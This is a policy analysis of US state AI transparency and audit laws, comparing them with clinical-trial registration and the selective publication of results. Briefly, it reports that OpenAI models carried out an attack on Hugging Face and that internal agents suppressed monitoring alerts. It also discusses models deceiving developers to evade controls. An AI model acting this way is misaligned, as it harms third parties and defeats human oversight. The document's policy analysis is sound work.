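The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The required summaries therefore need not cover tests of how a chatbot affects a distressed teenager, although at least eight states are suing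 OpenAI over harms of that kind.

| Information | Who must supply it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review once a year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Basic facts about the model | All frontier developers | The public | By deployment |
| Summary of risk assessments and results | Large developers | The public | By deployment |
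| Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

The Office of Emergency Services is the state agency that handles disasters. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

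Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that publishes no report breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. Even the maximum fine is small for a large developer. It would be 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU.

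### Which tests the law requires

SB 53 does not specify which tests developers must run or how good those tests must be. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assessments of whether a model has reached them, and the use of third parties. The transparency report summarizes the developer's assessments under that framework.

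The law therefore requires a large developer to have a method of assessing catastrophic risk, to do what it promises in its framework, and to disclose the results, but the method does not have to be good. The developer can keep the results of tests outside the framework private. A framework with no assessments would probably violate the law, but one that promised a single inexpensive test might not. A developer can also comply without using outside evaluators, as long as it reports that none took part.

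SB 53 lets each developer decide how demanding its own duty to test is. Suppose one company promises in its framework to run ten demanding tests of hacking ability, and a rival promises one multiple-choice quiz. California can fine the first company if it skips a test, and the company must summarize all ten. The rival can comply by running its quiz and publishing the result. Economic theory predicts that a duty to publish discourages testing unless companies also have a duty to test.

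However, a developer that wants to cut down its framework must publish any material change with a justification, so critics can see what it removed. A developer that also sells in the EU must meet the testing standard there. If it uses the same tests for both, its public reports in California will cover tests rigorous enough for the EU.

### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a broader safety bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom convened a working group to propose something better. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization, led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report based its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". Under this approach, developers still design the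 safety measures, because they know the most about their own models, but they have to produce evidence that others can check.

According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations and takes a "very light-touch approach". An earlier Assembly analysis describes amendments that brought the bill closer to the group's report, such as a requirement to include capability thresholds.

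The law relies more on trusting developers than on checking their reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This objection is largely correct. No official routinely receives the test data behind a report or has a right under SB 53 to repeat the tests, and the law omits the outside audits that Wiener's earlier bill included.

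Whistleblowers may be the best check SB 53 has on developers. The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or to federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the reporting employee monthly on the investigation. These employees know which tests the company ran and which results it left out of its system card, and readers can rarely discover this themselves. SB 53 does not protect staff whose jobs don't involve these risks, although other California law gives them some protection.

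### The record of the first year

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and a similar model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, shortly after. Both system cards rate the model on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, the categories of OpenAI's own framework. The main difference in the ratings is that OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, for the first time at a launch, though it said it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level.

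SB 53 thus changed little about what OpenAI reported on these models, probably because the company already published more than the law requires. But the law gave OpenAI's framework legal force, so in 2026 the company could be fined for failing to follow it, whereas in 2025 it could only be criticized.

Within days, according to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with this release. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required the safeguards only if a model with high hacking ability could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the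 system card, but it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

OpenAI's reading may be sincere, but sincerity would not necessarily protect the company. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. A court would have to decide what the ambiguous sentence meant, and The Midas Project cannot bring that case under SB 53 because only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The dispute does show one benefit of the law, which is that outsiders could compare a binding promise with a published account of what the company had done.

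The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims to have found a pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with a release. It adds that companies write the standards others judge them by. The group looks for violations, so its list shows what can go wrong but not how often.

Few official figures exist for the first year. An undated legal guide, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, said that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was directing companies to a contact address. The office's yearly reports on incidents and the attorney general's on whistleblowers will not begin until January 2027, and both will contain anonymized totals.

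The most detailed study so far is *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. It describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed, so the law tries to produce evidence for later decisions. The report concludes that SB 53 is a critical first step, but that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

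The study leaves several implementation choices open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. These choices could determine whether the reports are informative. The study is sympathetic because Cuéllar helped lead the group whose approach it examines. He has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

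### Models that run inside the company

SB 53 requires the public report only when a developer deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. A developer can use a new model for months to write code or help train its successor without publishing anything about it, and doesn't have to publish a report at all if it never releases the model.

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January, starts using it internally, and releases it in August. On the standard schedule, the Office of Emergency Services could receive two summaries of the developer's risk assessments by July, while the public would wait until August for any information. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need them, and they are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that disclosing such assessments could threaten public safety. That justifies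 withholding a method of attack, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a model exists and has failed a test.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed this gap, because one of the two OpenAI models that carried it out was unreleased. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" if a foreign state had done it.

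SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and press accounts describe none of these. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion for tests might not apply, but a lawyer could dispute whether the other conditions were met.

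Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The proposal as reported is about monitoring and security, so it would not necessarily give the public more test results.

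On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed the company in September. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither report mentions a claim under SB 53.

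The remedies may partly explain the choice of law. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

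The case could affect what developers publish whichever side wins. It gives them a reason to write less down, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But it also gives them a reason to publish more, because he says that OpenAI's lack of transparency has left the full extent of the violations unknown.

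### How New York's law differs

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. As a result, California and New York now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

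The differences are in administration:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement from large developers |
| Supervisor | No dedicated office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

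Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must register by filing a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement must give the developer's identity, contact information and, if it is privately held, its owners. The developer must also pay a share of the department's costs for administering the disclosures. The state will therefore know who is building frontier models before release, but the statement doesn't include test results. The AI Law Wiki, which is also the source for the penalties in the table, puts the fine for not filing at $1,000 a day. The original bill would have allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million.

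The new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, could matter more than the fines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office has the power to make rules. If those rules can specify what a summary of test results must contain, New York could correct the law's main weakness without new legislation. Davis Polk adds that the office shares enforcement with the attorney general, so two authorities can act against a developer.

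New York may also be able to draw on an evaluation center at Binghamton University, a public institution. Staff who run tests themselves could help the office recognize weak ones. But they could not confirm a developer's result without access to the model, which neither the framework nor the transparency report provides.

### Trade secrets and the cost to smaller firms

Developers object that a detailed report could help rivals copy their methods. To address this, SB 53 lets developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

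Allowing redactions should protect real secrets, but nobody routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read the unredacted version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers may seldom need to redact their test results, because the law requires only a summary and they can leave details out of it without marking the omission.

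Forcing companies to disclose trade secrets also raises a constitutional question, since the government may not take property without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. It found a possible taking where the law had promised the company confidentiality, but none where the company submitted its data knowing that the government could disclose them. A developer that releases a model under SB 53 likewise knows the disclosure rules in advance, and its right to redact further weakens any claim that its property was taken.

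Cost is the other common objection. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. Reporting does take up a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. If a framework and its reports cost $3 million a year, that is 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.015% for one with $20 billion. But companies below that threshold need to publish only basic facts, and most AI startups never train a model near the computing threshold.

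The revenue threshold leaves out small companies, which can also train dangerous models. A company with $490 million in revenue can release a frontier model without publishing any test results. The legislature accepted this for now and acknowledged that it might need to pass another law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027.

Complying with different rules in many states would cost developers more than complying with any one state's rules. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a Michigan bill that drops the computing threshold and covers any company that spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on one model. It suggests that states keep their definitions aligned, as New York has mostly done.

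Large developers may also favor costly rules that burden their competitors. OpenAI said that better security for training and evaluation took "substantial engineering work" (Fortune, 2026). It has already paid for that work, so it would gain an advantage if the law required the same of everyone. Its proposed amendment could still be good, but legislators should ask what it would cost a smaller company.

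### Whether the reports become boilerplate

A large developer might try to satisfy SB 53 with one sentence: "We assessed the model for cyberattack risk under our framework and found it below our threshold." This arguably summarizes both an assessment and its result, but it omits the test, the score and the token limit, so a reader can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was too easy. The law also doesn't require a developer to say who paid its outside evaluators or what access they had, which are the details that earlier voluntary reports most often left out.

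Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. Reason Foundation supports the law's narrow scope but says the main test is whether its reports contain useful information.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Even a report with little detail commits the company to a claim, and a large developer faces a fine if the claim is materially misleading and the developer had no reasonable basis for it. This argument is weaker when reports are vague, because vague claims are hard to prove false.

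A state could set minimum contents for the reports while letting developers choose their tests and methods. It could require the name and version of each test, the score, the number of attempts, the computing limit and any human comparison score, and let developers redact details that would help an attacker. Readers could then see when a developer had chosen weak methods.

### Whether compelled reports breach the First Amendment

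The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech, so a developer could argue that a state cannot force it to publish its views on how dangerous its product is.

Courts are lenient toward rules that require disclosure of plain facts about a product or service. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and does not burden the speaker too heavily. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this standard to a California rule that made certain pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded abortions.

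Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California are closer to SB 53. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a child-safety law that made online companies report whether their services exposed children to harmful content. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found both reporting duties probably violated the First Amendment, because they made companies give opinions on contested questions about speech. The reports in *NetChoice* would have gone only to the state, so keeping a report confidential doesn't remove the problem.

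A challenger could say that "catastrophic risk" also calls for an opinion, and that an AI model's output is itself speech. California can persuasively reply that SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not which ideas are acceptable, and that it lets each developer define its own thresholds. Much of the content is factual information about a commercial product, such as its release date and test results. The ban on misleading statements is also easier to defend than a duty to speak, because the First Amendment gives false commercial claims little protection.

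The summary of risk assessments is the part most open to legal challenge, because it mixes results with judgment. In November 2025, while an appeal was pending, the same appeals court suspended a California law requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but did not suspend one requiring them to report their emissions. The court gave no reasons, so the order is only weak evidence that courts are more likely to uphold requirements to report measurements than requirements to assess risks. If they are, a rule requiring AI developers to publish scores and test settings would be easier to defend in court than one requiring conclusions, and more useful to readers.

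## Clinical trials: what happened when the law required results to be published

A reader of a transparency report in California usually can't tell which tests the developer ran but left out. Medicine has the same problem with drug trials. The company that makes a drug usually runs the trials, earns more when they succeed, and for decades could leave the failures unpublished. Since 2005, medical journals and then US law have required companies to announce trials in advance and publish the results, and researchers have measured how well this worked.

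### How failed antidepressant trials disappeared

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the plans before the trials begin. The FDA's files therefore include trials that were never published in a medical journal. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

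| FDA's view of the trial | Article reported success | Article reported no clear success | No article | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |

The journal articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). The drugs' average effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

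The drugs still did better than a placebo in the FDA's data, so the journal articles exaggerated a real benefit. The study could not determine whether companies had withheld articles or editors had rejected them.

### What the journals and Congress required

The US government opened a public registry of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would require registration. From 2005 a company that wanted to publish in those journals had to register its trial before the first participant enrolled, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* Registrations rose by 73% within five months that year, according to an update of the antidepressant study by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022).

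Although the editors could refuse articles, they had no power to make anyone write one. Congress went further in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), which requires the sponsor, the organization in charge of a trial, to register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The sponsor must also post summary results on the registry within a year after the last participant is examined for the main outcome, even if no journal accepts them. The act covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, but not the small early trials known as phase 1.

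The act left so much doubt about which trials it covered that outsiders could not reliably measure compliance. The government settled the question in a regulation called the Final Rule, which took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. In February 2020 a federal court extended the reporting requirement to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

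### How registration exposes a missing or altered result

A registry entry gives the trial's purpose, design and main outcome. It also gives the completion date, so anyone can check a year later whether the sponsor has posted results. Without the entry, an outsider would not know that a result was missing.

When a company has to name a trial's main outcome in advance, readers can detect another kind of selective reporting. Suppose a company measures 20 outcomes for a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one appears to improve is 64%. The company could write an article about that outcome and call the trial a success. If it registered a different main outcome beforehand, readers can compare the article with the registration and see that the outcome changed.

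*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examines 105 antidepressant trials and reports that ten negative ones appeared positive in print because the articles left out unfavorable outcomes or changed which outcome was the main one. According to the paper, readers could not have discovered this without the FDA's files.

Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, both of which failed on their main outcome, show a subtler method. The company published them only as a single combined article, which departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out. The article reported a statistically significant combined result, but the result was not significant when Turner, Cipriani and colleagues combined the two trials under the original plan.

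Registration makes changes to a trial's stated objectives easier to find but does not prevent them. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) describes research which found that some companies under competitive pressure edit these objectives after a trial has ended, while others publish positively worded papers alongside the required results. Companies can do either while formally complying with the rules.

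### How many sponsors obey

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified every trial on the registry with results due under the Final Rule by September 16, 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 40.9% had reported on time and 63.8% had reported either on time or late, which left 1,523 with no results. The share reporting on time stopped rising in July 2018, six months after the first deadline.

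Some results were missing for reasons other than companies hiding bad news. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other nongovernmental sponsors. Trials run by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, so many sponsors may have lacked the staff or the will to fill in the forms. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, as one would expect if they were withholding some unfavorable results.

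The newest official figure is from April, when FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. The agency had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The 29.6% figure is slightly better than the one from 2019, but the two come from different methods, so the improvement may not be real.

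Weak enforcement probably explains much of this. A trial that is a year overdue could in principle cost its sponsor more than $3.6 million. In practice, the FDA first sends a preliminary notice. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reported in April 2026 that the agency had sent 232 of these since 2013. The FDA may then send a formal notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem or risk a fine. In July 2026, the enforcement list on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page showed eight formal notices and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that letters went to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

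A sponsor that wants to hide a result can therefore withhold it until a formal notice arrives, which will probably never happen. By 2022 the FDA could have collected more than $5 billion in fines. An advocacy group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the agency to start collecting them. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to make its preliminary notices public but refused to impose the fines, citing its discretion.

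Outsiders have done some of the FDA's work. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists overdue trials and ranks sponsors. It can do this because the registry is public and the Final Rule states clearly which trials it covers. The institute was still updating the site in November 2026.

### Whether published results became more complete

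Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the antidepressant study on four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as successes. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published in line with the FDA's judgment, compared with four of 37 (11%) for the older drugs, a slightly different count from the 2008 study's. Journal articles exaggerated the average effect of the newer drugs half as much as that of the older ones.

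The paper also lists each trial's registry number, if it has one. All 22 trials with a number were published in a journal, two of them (the desvenlafaxine trials) in the combined article. Of the eight without a number, six were never published. This pattern is consistent with registration discouraging companies from withholding results, but five of those six trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so it may reflect one company's choices more than any effect of registration.

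Studies of other products also found large improvements after FDAAA:

| Trials behind FDA approvals | Results on the registry before FDAAA | Results on the registry after FDAAA |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric and neurological drugs | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| High-risk heart devices | 7 of 48 | 98 of 117 |

The first row comes from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*. Before the law, 17 of 29 unsuccessful trials of these drugs went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of six afterwards. The second row comes from *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*.

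These rates are much higher than the 63.8% that DeVito and colleagues found among all trials due to report results. The two studies that found them looked only at trials that supported an approval. A company seeking approval has already given its results to the FDA and has good reason to maintain a good relationship with the agency. The law seems to work best when the company wants something from the regulator.

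*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined whether registration changes how often trials succeed. It covered 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

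None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, and all of the later ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some outcome other than the main one. If the researchers could have chosen the main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in almost half of the later trials, close to the rate among the earlier ones.

This is suggestive, but other things changed around 2000 besides registration, and the study cannot separate their effects. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, researchers compared treatments with a placebo about as often in both periods, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Kaplan and Irvin still say their study does not allow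 a causal claim.

### How disclosure rules change which trials companies run

*Trials, tricks and transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) applies the economic theory of disclosure to medicine. In their model, a compulsory trial registry can lead to the disclosure of every result even if posting results is voluntary, because doctors who know that a trial took place can infer that unposted results were unfavorable.

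The overdue trials on ClinicalTrials.gov suggest that this mechanism is weak in practice. Sponsors leave results unposted even though the law requires them to post, so withholding results evidently does them little harm. Few doctors are likely to search a registry for missing results before prescribing a drug.

*Trials, Tricks and Transparency* also concludes that full transparency deters companies from running trials by reducing what they gain from them. Suppose a company sells a drug that doctors already prescribe for a second illness without firm evidence. A trial of that use costs $30 million and is equally likely to succeed or fail. Success would bring in $100 million, while a published failure would cost $60 million in lost sales. A company that can hide a failure expects to gain $20 million from the trial, so it runs it. A company that must publish expects to lose $10 million, so it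 doesn't run the trial, and doctors don't find out whether the drug works for the second illness.

The deterrent should be weaker for a new drug, since the company cannot sell it at all without trials.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

An AI developer, like a drug company, tests its own product and profits from good results. It can also see many results before choosing which to report, as AI companies did when they picked the best of several private entries on a public leaderboard.

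DeVito and colleagues could count violations because the Final Rule defined exactly which trials had to report and by when. California and New York don't specify what the summaries they require from AI developers must contain, so no outsider could produce a similar count. More precise rules could fix this, but the federal government took ten years to write such rules for clinical trials.

The comparison partly fails because AI researchers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model's hacking ability is. Heart trials can count deaths and strokes, which mean the same thing for every drug. A model's score on a hacking test can depend heavily on the token limit. A developer that registered only "a test of hacking ability" would be almost as free as before to choose the measure and the token limit after seeing the results.

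AI developers in the US do not need a government agency's approval to release a model. The FDA's power to approve drugs gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, and it gave Turner and colleagues a nearly complete set of trial records to compare with journal articles. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Model Report that developers send to the EU's AI Office, but the office cannot withhold approval and the public cannot read the reports.

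AI models also change much faster than drugs. A drug stays the same molecule for as long as a company sells it, so a result published a year late is still useful. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6.2 before the end of the year. A registry for AI would need deadlines of days or weeks and a rule about when an updated model needs new tests.

The hardest difference to overcome is that an AI developer can test in secret. A drug trial needs patients and clinics, so it is difficult to run one quietly and then register it as new after seeing the result. A developer can run many evaluations on its own computers in an afternoon and register only the ones its model passed. But an outsider with access to the model can often repeat an AI test within days, while repeating a drug trial takes new patients and perhaps years. Good outside access would therefore make registration less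 important for AI than for drugs.

### Registering AI evaluations in advance

Several proposals would bring advance registration, usually called preregistration, to AI. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that publishers should require it for AI research, which no venue did at the time. It acknowledges that researchers in other fields say preregistration adds stress and lengthens projects, though they recommend it overall. Like the medical editors' rule of 2005, such a requirement would apply only to people who wanted to publish in the venues that imposed it, and AI developers usually announce safety results in their own system cards.

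Two reporting standards apply the idea to evaluations more directly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the standard for chemical and biological tests, asks a developer to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits dangerous tests, because the developer can prove what it planned without showing the test to an attacker. The standard's stated purpose is to stop developers from changing their criteria after they see the scores.

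Reuel and colleagues ask about an earlier stage, when researchers build the test. Their reporting form has an item on whether the builders publicly registered their plan before they finished the evaluation. The plan should say what the test will measure, what claims it is meant to support, and how the builders will choose or exclude tasks. A registered plan would help reveal whether someone had dropped the tasks on which a favored model did badly. Both standards are voluntary, and a developer can satisfy the disclosure item in *STREAM (ChemBio)* by telling readers that it registered nothing.

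*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports a trial of preregistration with language models. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first ran two tasks in 11 configurations on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On March 25, 2026, they registered their full method and the rules for choosing which future models to include. They then applied the method to six models released later, using the first, Grok 4.20, as the main test and the other five to check whether the finding held for newer models.

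This design prevents secret testing, because the researchers could not have tried their method on models that did not yet exist. The rapid release of new models also helps, because researchers soon have another one to test. However, the experiment was about research methods, and no developer was using it to judge whether its own model was safe to release.

A developer can test its model long before releasing it, so registering a test shortly before release would prove little. The developer would have to register the test before training had produced a model worth testing, and specify the test version, the number of attempts, the token limit and the score that would count as dangerous. The EU's Code already requires signatories to do part of this privately, by setting risk tiers in advance.

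Suppose a developer gave a third party a list of 12 such tests when training began, and its system card later reported nine. Readers could ask about the other three without knowing what they contained. But a developer with no duty to test could avoid the question by registering only nine.

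## Illinois and the proposed FRONTIER Act: compulsory outside audits

An auditor who can read a developer's internal records may discover that it ran twelve tests but reported only nine, which people without that access can rarely find out. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by having licensed outsiders judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough.

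### What Illinois requires from 2027 and from 2028

SB 315 copies most of California's law, including its definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The yearly audit is the main addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

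The text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* phases in the duties over two years:

| Duty | Who | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the state and pay a share of its costs | Large developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers, with test summaries from large ones | January 1, 2027 |
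| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | Large developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | January 1, 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | January 1, 2028 |

In 2027, large developers must summarize the assessments they made under their frameworks, although Illinois won't require a framework until 2028. This gap should matter little because California already requires a framework. The audits may cause a longer delay because the act gives the auditor no deadline, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

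### What the auditor checks and who reads the report

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries about internal use. Section 10 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and limits what a developer may redact. Incident reports come under a different section, so the audit does not cover them.

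The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The auditor can therefore compare a public summary with the results behind it and judge whether a redaction was needed. No official in California routinely makes either check. For security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

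The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. It must also explain what evidence the auditor reviewed and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have the power to do their jobs.

An outside auditor's report might have settled the dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor would have had to decide what an ambiguous sentence in the framework meant and sign the conclusion, though perhaps not until a year after the release.

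Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can also ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too. They may therefore see no more than the public does, and would then have to rely on the auditor's judgment.

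The fine for failing to hire an auditor is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A thorough audit of a large developer could cost more, so the fine alone may not persuade a company to pay for one.

### A company can pass with a weak test

An audit of compliance checks whether a developer did what it promised. SB 315 does not require an audit of adequacy, which would check whether the promise was good enough.

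Of the two companies described earlier, one promises in its framework to run ten demanding tests of hacking ability, and the other promises one multiple-choice quiz. If the first company runs only nine of its tests, the auditor may have to report a material deviation, while the second passes the audit if it runs its quiz and summarizes the result accurately. A reader who compared only the auditors' conclusions would think the second company was more careful.

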